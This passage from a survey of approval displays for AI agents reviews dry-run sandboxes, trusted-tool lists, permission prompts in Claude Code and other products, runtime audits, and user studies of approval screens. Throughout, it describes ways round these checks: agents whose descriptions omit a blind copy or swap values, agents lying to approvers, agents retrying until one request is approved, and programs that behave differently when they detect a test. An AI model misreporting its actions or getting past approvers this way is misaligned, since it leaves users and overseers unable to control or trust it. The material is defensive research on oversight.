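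Both main results depend on a list of trusted tools. The prototype lets a command pass without asking only if the command's program is on the list and the prototype detects no danger in the command. If the program isn't on the list, the prototype marks the command as uninspectable by default. It marked 83.4% of the ordinary commands as uninspectable for this reason alone. All 133 abuses that passed unnoticed used programs on the list.

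Adding programs to the list would reduce unnecessary warnings, but someone can misuse each added program without causing a prompt. Removing programs has the opposite effect. Better decoding helps a little. After Weng added a check for writes outside the agent's workspace and improved the detection of credential reads, the share of unnoticed abuses fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. Some of the remaining abuses were minor, including 85 that wrote to temporary folders and similar places and 8 that did things like creating a directory. But Weng concludes that a program that only reads commands can't avoid the trade-off, and suggests observing what the commands do as they run.

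### Running the command first

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a system that does this, called CAPER. Their example is an agent that has to remove old build files and recompile a project. It proposes `make clean && make`, which is a normal way to do so. What `clean` deletes depends on a file in the project called the Makefile:

```text
Workspace A    make clean && make    deletes src/ and .git/
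Workspace B    make clean && make    deletes build/
```

In workspace A, the command destroys the source code and its history. An approver who sees only the command has the same information in both cases.

CAPER runs the agent's commands in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. It handles each command as follows:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container, whose network access is off.
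2. It runs the command and records the files it opens, the connections it attempts and the text it prints. The agent doesn't receive any output yet.
3. Fixed code reduces the recording to a short report of lasting file changes, connection attempts, output and reads of protected files such as passwords. For small text files the report includes a diff.
4. An approver compares the report with the user's task.
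5. If the approver agrees, CAPER keeps the changed container and gives the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

An approved command runs only once. The local changes in the report have already happened inside the container, and approval makes them permanent, so they can't differ from what the approver saw. EffectGuard, by contrast, needs its second check because it executes the call after the dry run.

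Code produces the report from the recording, so it is a structured display of effects. Its median size was 0.9 KB, against 62.5 KB for the recording, and it includes a count of the events left out. In one test, a database migration also dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was enough for the approver to block the command.

The approver in these experiments was a language model. SABER is a set of 682 tasks in which a coding agent can cause specific harm. With CAPER, 6.7% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems and 19.7% without any approval. The researchers also built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that damages files. Each has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Of the 102 tasks with a damaging tool, 7.8% ended in harm with CAPER, compared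 with 35.3% with the best existing system.

The twins make it possible to separate good judgment from general caution. Wu and colleagues gave the same approving model different information:

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
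| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The same, plus observed effects without file diffs | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Showing the approver predicted effects prevented harm about as well as showing it observed ones, since 3.9% and 7.8% are only four and eight tasks. But predictions left the approver unsure, and it still blocked most of the safe commands, which it could approve when shown observed effects. This is some evidence against having a model describe a command's effects, even when the model can read the files involved.

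An approver who sees a call's observed effects still has to judge them competently. A weaker model given those effects blocked 4.9% of safe twins instead of 53.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Wu and colleagues didn't test human approvers, who might use the report better or worse than either model.

### What a rehearsal can't show

Restoring a snapshot undoes only what happened inside the container. It can't undo an email or a payment, so CAPER has to turn the network off during the run. The report can still show which address a program tried to contact and which files it had read beforehand, but not what the server would have answered. If a script downloads a list of files and then deletes the files on it, a run without the network would probably stop at the download, before deleting anything.

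Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a program that records each request and returns a placeholder answer. A deployment could also allow downloads from approved sites, such as software package repositories, because the container's snapshot covers whatever is downloaded. Neither option makes it possible to try out a message to a customer.

A single run may also be unrepresentative, because a program can behave differently at the end of the month or when it detects a test environment. An approval therefore shouldn't automatically cover the next run of the same command. The researchers also didn't test attackers who split a harmful change across several commands that each look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* addresses this problem by combining the steps.

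### The price of showing effects

The added computing time is small. CAPER's container added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, and the cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019. In the PostgreSQL tests, a write with a condition check took a median of 0.19 milliseconds. People are likely to lose more time when a check fails and they have to approve again. If a group's membership changes every hour, a strict check could make an email to it almost impossible to send, whereas a subset check would require a new approval only when someone had joined.

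This takes more engineering work because every tool needs its own dry run. The dry run has to use the same code as the real operation as far as possible, or a later change to the tool could leave the dry run showing its old behavior. If an outside company supplies the dry run, the reviewer also has to trust that company to represent its own service accurately. It seems sensible to start with tools that make irreversible changes or accept broad filters, and to leave out read-only tools.

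Many tools offer no dry run at all. An email service may not have one, although the runtime can still expand the recipients and hash the attachment. A payment service might quote the fee and the exchange rate but not reveal whether the payee's bank will accept the money. For such tools a designer can sometimes limit the effect instead of predicting it:

- The call can include a maximum, such as `max_records: 12`, which the server enforces.
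- The runtime can hold an approved email for ten minutes so that the sender can cancel it.
- The agent can prepare a draft or an unpublished version for a person to inspect.

If none of these is possible, the card should show "effect not checked" next to the exact arguments, so the reviewer doesn't mistake an accurate copy of the call for a prediction of its result.

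## What do today's agent products, protocols and libraries display?

A typical approval prompt today shows one command or the name of a tool, with a button to allow it. Most prompts show far less than a card with checked effects would. Many libraries for building agents include no approval screen, so each developer has to write one.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends showing users a tool's inputs and asking them to confirm sensitive operations. It requires neither, so an application that shows only the tool's name can still conform. The protocol's first version, from November 2024, has the same wording.

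The specification's overview page, Model Context Protocol (2025), is stricter and requires users to understand and consent to every operation. But Li and colleagues point out that the protocol can't enforce this. It also has no way to limit consent to particular arguments or to withdraw consent later.

If Tom's `send_email` tool came from such a server, the dialog could show the model's values alongside a name and description written by the server's developer. Servers can also annotate a tool, for example as read-only. An annotation is only the developer's claim, so an application should rely on it to skip a prompt only if it trusts the server.

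The protocol also lets a server send the user a question as a form, a feature called elicitation. Kodathala and colleagues ran this feature in the protocol's Python library and found that the server's message reached the application unchanged and that two different payments could produce identical forms. Answering such a form therefore doesn't approve any particular call. The specification already directs sensitive questions to a separate web page.

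### Claude Code's prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the exact command it wants to run. Anthropic's documentation gives an example in which the agent asks to run a project's tests:

| Text on the screen | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The title "Bash command", the question and the answers | Anthropic's programmers |
| `npm test` | The model, in the `command` argument |
| "Run the test suite" | The model, in the `description` argument |
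| `npm test *`, the scope of "don't ask again" | Code, which derives it from the command |

The description is a free-text summary in the tool call. Anthropic's developer guide lists it as an input to the shell tool, alongside the command. A renderer that copies every argument will therefore also copy the model's account of its own action, and the example prompt doesn't mark `npm test` as the only part that will run. A schema could give such arguments their own type so that the renderer can label them as untrusted.

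Developers can build their own agents on the same software, but their code has to draw the approval screen from the tool's name and inputs. For a command, Anthropic's sample code prints the command and any description. For any other tool, it prints the whole input object, so Tom's email would appear as raw data.

The sample treats file changes the same way, although Claude Code shows a diff. A developer can easily compute a diff for an edit, because the inputs include the old and new text. When the agent writes a whole file, the inputs contain only the path and the new contents, so the renderer has to read the old file to show what would change.

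Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that answer would allow. That is a good rule for any standing permission, but the user still has to understand the pattern shown. For example, `ls *` allows the file-listing command `ls`, while `ls*`, without the space, also allows `lsof`, a different program. Because devbox runs other programs, `devbox run *` would also allow a command that deletes the project.

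The options are coarser for tools from outside servers. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and the code editor Cursor offer only "allow" or "always allow" for each of these tools as a whole. Choosing "always allow" for Tom's email tool would approve every later recipient and attachment. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code also skips any rule in a settings file meant to restrict an outside tool by its arguments.

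### How often other products ask, and what they show

The 15 products with runtime approval in Wang and colleagues' survey differ in what they ask about. Most ask about single commands or calls. These examples show the range:

| Product | What the user approves | What the prompt shows |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Actions | Each call to an outside service | A request to allow the action, with no context |
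| Manus, a general-purpose agent | Each terminal command | The same |
| Claude Code | Each command or file edit | The command, or a diff |
| Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent | An expansion of the agent's permissions | The command and why it is risky |
| GitHub Copilot's agent mode | Actions that would leave a restricted environment | A summary, with details on demand |
| Devin, a coding agent | A plan, then the finished code | The plan, then a diff |

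OpenAI's coding agent Codex also lets actions run without a prompt inside a restricted environment, called a sandbox, and prompts the user when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reported that a sandbox cut the number of Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Because actions inside the boundary run without approval, a user who sets it too widely will see no prompt for some harmful actions.

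Diffs and plans are the fullest displays, but they appear with the less common kinds of approval. Everyday prompts mostly show one line of raw text. Technical users can often judge such a line, but Wang and colleagues note that other people usually can't.

The survey doesn't show how many products use a structured display, because its categories don't record where the displayed text comes from. For instance, the reason Gemini CLI displays for a risk could come from a fixed rule or from a model. Wang and colleagues also worked from public documentation available in April 2026. One researcher classified most of the systems, and a second did spot checks.

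Many products remember an "always allow" answer but rarely help users keep track of what they have allowed. Wang and colleagues found no product that shows how much the agent's access has grown during a session. Even if each prompt is accurate, a user who has granted many permissions can't see their combined scope.

### Ten libraries tested

Products like these come with a screen, whereas libraries usually give developers a pause and some data. Kodathala and colleagues examined what that pause guarantees in nine agent runtimes by writing a test for each and running it in an isolated environment. They replaced the language model with a stand-in, so the results don't depend on a model's choices. They assessed a tenth runtime, OpenClaw, by reading its released code, because its approval process needs a live model. They didn't run Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

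One of the nine, smolagents, has no built-in approval. Some of the others have more than one approval mechanism, which the researchers counted separately. For eight mechanisms they could test whether the action that runs is the one the person approved:

| Runtime | Can the call change after approval? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's code approval, Model Context Protocol's Python library | Not in these tests |
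| Google ADK | Yes, by software that can write to its stored sessions |
| LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI | Yes |
| CrewAI's approval hook | Yes, but the researchers rate the gap as minor |

A developer could thus write an excellent renderer for LangGraph and still have no binding. In five mechanisms, one approval could also trigger two executions if the software restored an earlier state of the run. The researchers could test seven mechanisms for a limit on the number of waiting requests, and none had one. In five runtimes, a single model turn could put 20 requests in front of a reviewer.

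The finding that runtimes leave the rendering to developers has weaker support than these results. Most of the runtimes have no display to test, so Kodathala and colleagues relied on code and documentation. They also used code and documentation to check for signed approval records that an outsider could verify, and found no runtime that produces them.

The audit covers what a developer gets by default. A careful team could display the arguments properly, store each approval with a single-use number and resume runs only from a trusted service. But many developers probably start from a library's sample code, so weak samples are likely to end up in real products.

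### The payment card and OpenClaw's card

Kodathala and colleagues attacked the part of the Agent Payments Protocol that checks whether a purchase fits the user's signed authority, and it rejected every attempt to redirect a payment or stretch its terms. They also read the source code of the protocol's sample card, which has weaker protections. The card shows the merchant's chosen name instead of the identifier, doesn't limit the name's length, and doesn't reveal invisible characters. They treat these as faults in the sample because the specification already calls for a trusted display.

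Spending limits have a similar problem. The protocol counts earlier purchases toward a budget only if the developer's software records them and supplies the running total. Without that total, two payments of 300 euros would each be allowed under a budget of 500 euros. A card showing "up to EUR 500 in total" would then be wrong, even though it copies the signed figure correctly.

OpenClaw, an agent that can run shell commands, has the best display in the audit. Its card shows invisible characters, limits text length and hides secrets such as passwords. No other runtime in the audit ships a card that does the first two. When a user chooses "allow always", OpenClaw ties the permission to the command's resolved arguments and the folder it runs in, which seems narrower than a text pattern like `npm test *`.

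Hiding secrets can make two commands that use different passwords look identical. A designer can avoid this by storing each secret under a name and displaying the name, such as "password for the test database". This shows the reviewer which account the agent will use without exposing the password.

### From human prompts to automated approval

Auto mode, which makes a model the usual approver of actions in Claude Code, became the default for new sessions on several paid plans on 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had introduced it as a preview for teams who wanted to leave the agent working on long tasks. An October update announced the same change for most of Anthropic's other Claude apps. As recently as April 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system relied on a language model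 alone to determine whether an action was safe.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, human approval is still the default for enterprise plans, sessions paid for through an API key and agents that developers build with Anthropic's library. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable option called Auto-review.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system sorts actions:

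1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file readers, run immediately, as do actions covered by the user's narrow permission rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can inspect them later in the version history.
3. Other actions, such as shell commands and calls to outside services, go to a second model called the classifier. It quickly allows most of them and reasons at length only about those that its first check flags.

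Fixed rules remain in force, except that Claude Code temporarily ignores permissions so broad that they would let any command skip the classifier. It still asks a person whenever a user's rule requires it. Under the second step, a person reads the diff after the edit, if at all.

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that people had largely stopped reviewing permission prompts. Users approved 97% of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. In the company's own test, auto mode stopped 89% of dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for paid testers.

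The approval rate alone is weak evidence, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they don't approve everything automatically. But users can reject a plan over taste or priorities as well as safety, so the higher rejection rate for plans doesn't show that they check prose more carefully than commands.

### When a model reads the display

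Anthropic gives the classifier input close to raw fields, consisting of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Code first removes the agent's prose, the results of earlier calls and the description attached to each command. In the example above, a person would see "Run the test suite", but the classifier would receive only `npm test`.

Anthropic removes the agent's text so that it can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests on 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, the classifier did worse when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. With so few cases, small differences between arrangements could be chance.

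With this restricted view, if the agent cancels a job called `abc123` that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or invented it. The classifier also doesn't receive the contents of files that the agent has only read, so it would presumably have trouble assessing `make clean`, whose effect depends on such a file.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more facts about the effects of actions. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the classifier receives the current state of the project's files. Before the agent uploads code, software checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. A good card would show a person these kinds of facts, which come from the environment instead of the agent's own description.

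The origin of each piece of text matters as much for a model reviewer as for a human one, though the model doesn't need large type or a short page. When one agent hands work to another, the first agent's instructions appear where a user's request normally would. The classifier could mistake them for a person's wishes, so Anthropic also has it check the instructions before the handover.

### What still reaches a person

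Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. It always asks about some actions, such as deleting certain critical folders. Users therefore see fewer requests, and the ones they see are more likely to involve risky actions.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls and missed 17% of the cases where the agent went too far. At those rates, if 10 of 10,000 calls were harmful, it would block about 40 harmless calls and 8 harmful ones. If a person reviewed only the blocked calls, about one in six would be harmful, compared with one in a thousand if they reviewed every call. The reviewer would have good reason to read each card closely, but would not see a card for the two harmful calls that the classifier let through.

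When a call is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user for permission, and often no approval card appears. If the agent asks in its own words, the user gets a free-text summary of an action the classifier has judged dangerous. The runtime could attach the exact blocked call to the question and tie the answer to that call. It should also show the classifier's reason for blocking, labelled as a model's opinion, because a user who returns after several hours may not know what the agent was trying to do.

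## Do reviewers decide better from exact fields than from a description?

Human reviewers will probably decide better if they can see a call's exact fields, but the evidence is weaker than the engineering arguments for structured displays might suggest. In one experiment, people approved 55% of unsafe actions when the screen showed only a short description, and 43% when it also showed the exact fields. Language models acting as approvers improved much more. Studies of bank customers suggest that people may benefit less because many of them don't compare the values on the screen with anything.

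### Four screens for the same requests

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used only one screen and, after two practice rounds, decided on 12 requests from an agent that worked with email, shared documents or purchases. Six requests were harmless, and six broke a restriction the user had set.

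In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The four screens add information step by step:

1. The first screen gives a short description of the pending action.
2. The second adds the exact arguments of the tool call.
3. The third adds the user's original restriction and a log of all earlier steps in order of time.
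4. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, has the same facts as the third but arranges them differently. The restriction comes first, and a statement above the buttons explains that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and now wants to send it to the auditor.

The ledger's statement doesn't call the request a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction. There were 20 volunteers and 240 decisions for each screen:

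| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers who saw more information also refused more harmless requests, so part of the improvement could be general caution. But the gap between the two approval rates grew from 37 points on the first screen to 62 on the last, which means they also got better at telling the requests apart. Their confidence became more accurate too. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the right answer, fell from 0.210 to 0.143, compared with 0.25 for always answering "50% sure".

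The first two screens didn't show the user's restriction, so much of the improvement on the third screen may have come from telling reviewers which rule to apply. Any approval screen could do that by quoting the user's original request.

Better decisions took more effort. The median time doubled between the first screen and the last, and the average score on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27 to 43. Suppose a company's reviewers handle 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. At the study's rates, replacing the short description with the ledger would stop about three more harmful actions, but it would also block about 580 more harmless ones and add roughly 47 hours of reviewing. These estimates are rough because people who rarely see a harmful request would probably become less suspicious than the study's volunteers, half of whose requests were harmful.

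### Violations that no single call reveals

The exact arguments of the auditor's email look harmless, but the problem is where the file's contents came from, as with the restricted data in Tom's spreadsheet. The paper calls this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as an email to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the call itself.

To find cumulative violations, the ledger needs a record of where each file came from. A monitor that the agent can't alter records every tool call and its effects. If the agent writes a file z after reading z₁ to zₖ, the monitor keeps all of their origins:

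origins(z) ⊇ origins(z₁) ∪ … ∪ origins(zₖ)

The rule is deliberately cautious, since it doesn't require proof that the agent copied anything from a particular input. But it can't settle the auditor's case alone, because a file of permitted totals also comes from the raw rows. The monitor also has to consider how the agent derived the new file. If the record is incomplete, the monitor reports the result as unknown instead of treating the action as safe.

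The volunteers always saw correct consequence statements, but a real monitor may get them wrong. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor raised an alert on 69 of 80 cumulative violations. Without its memory of earlier steps, it found only 16.

The ledger also had no visible advantage when a violation depended on a chain of steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. The samples are small, but a single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files. A list of the steps might work better.

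### How much of the difference could be chance

The log and the ledger make the fairest comparison in the study because both screens contain the same facts. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 with the ledger. After adjusting for task type and other factors, the researchers estimated 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals with the ledger. The 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the data are compatible with no benefit.

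The interval is wide because 120 decisions by 20 people contain less information than 120 decisions by 120 people. One trusting volunteer can approve all six unsafe requests, and one unusually confusing scenario can mislead several volunteers. The researchers' statistical model accounts for both. The evidence for a time saving is slightly stronger, with an estimate of 5.4 seconds and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0.

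The comparison between the first two screens matters more for exact fields, but the paper doesn't give an interval for it. Volunteers approved 66 unsafe requests with the description and 52 when they also had the arguments. If all these decisions were independent, a 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 24 percentage points, and it would be wider if decisions by the same person tend to agree. The 31-point drop from the first screen to the last is much harder to explain by chance.

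The researchers also didn't preregister their analysis (publish a plan before collecting the data), so readers can't check whether they chose the measures or the model after seeing the results. The paper describes the analyses as exploratory.

Another limit is that the paper doesn't specify whether a model or a programmer wrote the description. The second screen also added the arguments to the description instead of replacing it, so the study measures the benefit of extra information. It doesn't show how people decide when an agent's description and the fields disagree.

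### Fifteen language models as approvers

Kodathala and colleagues tested that disagreement directly, but with language models as the reviewers. They showed 15 models from nine companies 23 requests that contained an attack and 11 harmless ones that looked somewhat suspicious. Each model judged every request four times in each of three forms, for 6,120 decisions in all. The forms were the agent's description alone, ASU's card with the description in a box marked untrusted, and the card without the description.

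From the description, the models refused 30% of the attacks. From the card with the untrusted box, they refused 98%. These are five of the models, with the pooled result for all 15:

| Model | Attacks refused from the description | Attacks refused from the card | Harmless requests refused from the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 40% | 100% | 36% |
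| Llama 4 Maverick | 37% | 96% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30% | 100% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13% | 90% | 0% |
| All 15 models | 30% | 98% | 16% |

The weakest model with the card did far better than the strongest one without it. In one attack, much like Tom's email, the agent's description left out a blind copy. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card.

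In three of the eight groups of attacks, the models refused nothing when they saw only the description because it contained no trace of the problem, so the result doesn't show that they read descriptions badly. One attack and one harmless request had identical descriptions, so no reader could have told them apart. In another group, the agent's text happened to repeat a suspicious web address, and the models refused 96% of those attacks without seeing the card. With the card, the models did worst on attacks in which the agent had replaced a value with another plausible one, refusing 88% of them.

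The researchers built these attacks to test the approval process, so the 30% applies to hostile descriptions and doesn't indicate how good agents' descriptions usually are. A well-behaved agent would often give the correct recipient and amount.

The models refused no harmless requests when shown the description, but they refused 16% when shown the card. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, because the researchers had put placeholder text where a real report or message would be, and only the card displayed it. The models gave the placeholder as their reason in 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would be about 2%. The flaw can't explain the card's success against attacks. Models shown the card would still have refused 92% of attacks even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder had been an approval.

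The remaining 15 refusals all concerned one payment, whose memo mentioned an earlier credit that wasn't in the user's task. Such a detail gives an honest reviewer a reason to object even when nothing is wrong. The human volunteers also refused more harmless requests as their screens showed more information, so a team that introduces exact cards should expect more questions about legitimate actions.

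### An approver who believes the agent's text

Showing the agent's text beside the fields made little difference to these models. When the researchers removed it, at most 2 of the 34 decisions changed for any model in the paired comparison, too few to distinguish from chance. The models' average refusal rate for harmless requests rose from about 16% to 19%, so the text may occasionally have helped explain an unusual but legitimate action.

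The agent's explanation had a far greater effect on one of Kodathala and colleagues' simulated approvers, a program that treats whatever the agent writes as true. When the agent lied, this program let through 54% of the AgentDojo attacks, whether it was given the card or only the description. With the explanation removed from the card, it let through 5%. These results follow almost directly from the program's rule. They show how much damage misplaced trust could do, but not how many people would trust the explanation.

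The program that compared everything also let through 54% when it had only the agent's description, but 3% when it had the card. The gateway's policy allowed those 3% without requiring approval. Because the program had the right answer, the researchers treat its performance as an upper limit that no person would reach.

The simulations are most useful for showing what a good display can't fix. With no limit on attempts, a simulated agent that kept sending requests until one was approved always succeeded against an imperfect approver. With ASU's limits, it still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials, depending on the approver's assumed error rates. Moving the card to a separate phone made no measurable difference, but none of these tests included an attack on the computer's own display, and protecting against such attacks is the main reason to use a phone.

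People might behave like the trusting program, like the language models or like neither. A model processes every field each time, but people can skip the fields, as bank customers often do.

### Bank customers and account numbers

Online banks have used something close to a structured display for many years. When a customer orders a transfer, the bank sends the account number and a one-time code to the customer's phone. A fixed program generates this message from the order the bank received. The customer is supposed to check the number and enter the code in the browser to confirm the transfer.

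AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, studied whether people check the account number before confirming a bank transfer. Participants made transfers at a simulated bank, using codes sent by text message. In some transfers, the message showed a different account number from the one they intended. Participants confirmed 21% of transfers in which at least five digits had changed and 61% of those in which only one had, according to *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007), a Queensland University of Technology news release about the experiment.

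The messages in this experiment were accurate, short and separate from the browser, but many wrong transfers still went through. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) concludes that people can't reliably verify long strings of digits. It proposes having the phone photograph the order on the computer screen, read the text and compare it with the bank's message. The phone read the details correctly in 49 of 60 attempts, which is too unreliable for daily use, though phone cameras have improved since. An agent gateway wouldn't need a camera, since its log already contains the account numbers of earlier payments.

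Alhanahnah and Chadwick (2016), in *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs*, tried to make people pay more attention by having a device read transfer details aloud. Ten students confirmed transfers on a simulated device with a small display, and then on one that also had speech. Seven missed a single changed digit on the display alone, compared with four when they also heard the number. All ten used the silent version first, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

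Alhanahnah and Chadwick repeated the test online with paid participants, each of whom used only one version. They varied how many digits had changed. Across all groups, 12% of the participants with the silent version noticed the change, compared with 33% of those with speech. The researchers discarded more than four fifths of the 2,249 submissions, mainly because people hadn't followed the instructions, and they suspect that many of the remaining participants accepted everything without looking. The low rates therefore partly reflect haste rather than an inability to see the change, but some people approve agents' requests just as hastily.

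Alhanahnah and Chadwick preferred a small handheld device to their own. Customers of many German banks typed the transfer details into it, and it computed a code from them. If the bank had received different details, the code didn't match and the bank rejected the transfer, so the customer didn't have to notice the difference. Similarly, for a large payment to a new supplier, Tom could have to enter the account number from the invoice before the agent's approval screen displays the number in the call. Fixed code would then compare the two. Typing 22 characters is tedious, so this would suit only a few payments, and it would be useless if Tom copied the number from the agent's message.

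Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices, using the same confirmation method as at their own bank. The researchers altered the second transfer. Most customers didn't verify the transfers at all, and many checked the details against the bank's web page instead of the invoice. The page showed the altered details too, so everything appeared to match. People with a technical background were less likely to make this mistake.

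Reviewers could make the same error with an approval screen that shows exact fields beside the agent's explanation. If Tom checks the account number in the fields against the one in the explanation, he is comparing two things the agent wrote. He needs to compare the field with the invoice, his own request or an earlier payment.

The bank experiments are old, and their participants weren't risking their own money. Account numbers are also harder to check than names or email domains. But a bank customer has the invoice and has usually just typed the details. Someone who delegates the payment to an agent may never have seen the correct account number, so they could be even less likely to spot a wrong one.

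### People checking an agent's finished work

Research on people who oversee agents has also found that a clearer display can increase their confidence without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

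In the first study, participants used the existing interface, which lists the agent's steps, summarises groups of them and includes screenshots. Working with the agent, they gave the wrong answer to a question about the price of family passes to an aquarium in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, the agent wrote in its log, a free-text summary, that it had added three items to a restaurant order. The participant believed this, although the cart on the screen, which showed the effect of the agent's actions, contained only two.

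The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A plausible overview apparently made them less likely to check the individual steps.

The researchers then built an interface around the list of requirements, added the agent's assumptions, and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. In the third study, each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the old one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and tasks, and asked participants to spend about five minutes on each answer.

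| Result | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to judge an answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when participants missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With 48 judgments per interface, the difference in accuracy amounts to two answers. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two extra correct judgments came from participants no longer rejecting right answers. The new interface helped participants find errors faster but didn't help them find more, and they were more confident about the errors they missed. All of these estimates are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants.

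The researchers based the new interface's check marks on the agent's own reasoning, which probably matters here. A green mark appeared beside each requirement the agent believed it had met, even if the agent was wrong. Although the interface looked highly structured, it was still showing the agent's claims, and a tidy layout may make such claims more convincing.

Confidence followed the opposite pattern in the ledger study, where volunteers became better calibrated as they received more evidence. This may be because the ledger's facts came from a record of events that didn't depend on the agent's account. But the two studies also differ in tasks, participants and measures of confidence, so this explanation needs its own test. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study judged answers after the work was finished and could search the web, whereas reviewers have to approve an action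 before it happens and usually do so in seconds.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also found that reviewers can make an effort and still miss defects. Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected the output while overseeing agents in several tasks, but they didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A company therefore can't judge its approval process by asking reviewers how sure they feel or by counting how often they open the details.

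### The experiment that is still missing

The studies reasonably support the claim that reviewers need exact data from a source other than the agent's account. Neither people nor models can object to a recipient that the screen omits. But the bank experiments show that many people overlook a wrong value even when it is displayed. The human reviewers in the ledger study did best when they also had the user's restriction and the relevant history, which suggests that a display should show both alongside the proposed action.

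None of these experiments showed human reviewers the same tool calls with a model's description alone, exact fields alone, or both. A designer needs this comparison to decide whether to include the agent's text on the approval card. The ledger study tested human reviewers but didn't show any of them the fields alone, and Kodathala and colleagues tested all three screens without human reviewers.

A good experiment would use descriptions that real agents wrote, including correct ones, ones with honest mistakes and ones that leave something out. Some calls should have an accurate description but a wrong value, as when the agent chooses the wrong Ruth and the description correctly identifies the one it chose. The fields would have little advantage in those cases, and the description might even be easier to check. Researchers should measure how often reviewers approve unsafe actions, how often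 they reject harmless ones and how long they spend reading. They should also ask reviewers afterwards what the action would have done.

An experiment to answer this question would have to be much larger than the existing studies. Suppose adding exact fields truly has the effect seen in the ledger study, a drop from 55% to 43%. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting that drop would need about 284 independent decisions on unsafe requests for each screen. If each person decides on six unsafe requests and those decisions have a correlation of 0.2, each screen would need about 95 people instead of 20.

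A study in which unsafe requests were as rare as they are in ordinary work would need even more people. If one request in 50 were unsafe, a reviewer would have to judge 300 requests to see six unsafe ones. A company that already uses approvals could run such a study more cheaply by inserting harmless test requests into its reviewers' normal work, as long as the reviewers had agreed to this and the gateway never executed the tests.

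## What do free-text summaries offer for long artifacts, and how can they sit beside exact fields?

Tom can read every field of his email in under a minute, so a summary would save him almost nothing. Suppose instead that an agent asks Nadia to accept a 12,000-word delivery contract for the shop. At 240 words a minute, reading it takes

12,000 ÷ 240 = 50 minutes

The exact fields of the call are the other party's name, the file's path and its hash, which don't show the approver what she would be agreeing to. A 300-word summary takes a little over a minute to read. It may be wrong, but without it she would probably only glance at the first page.

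### The case for a summary

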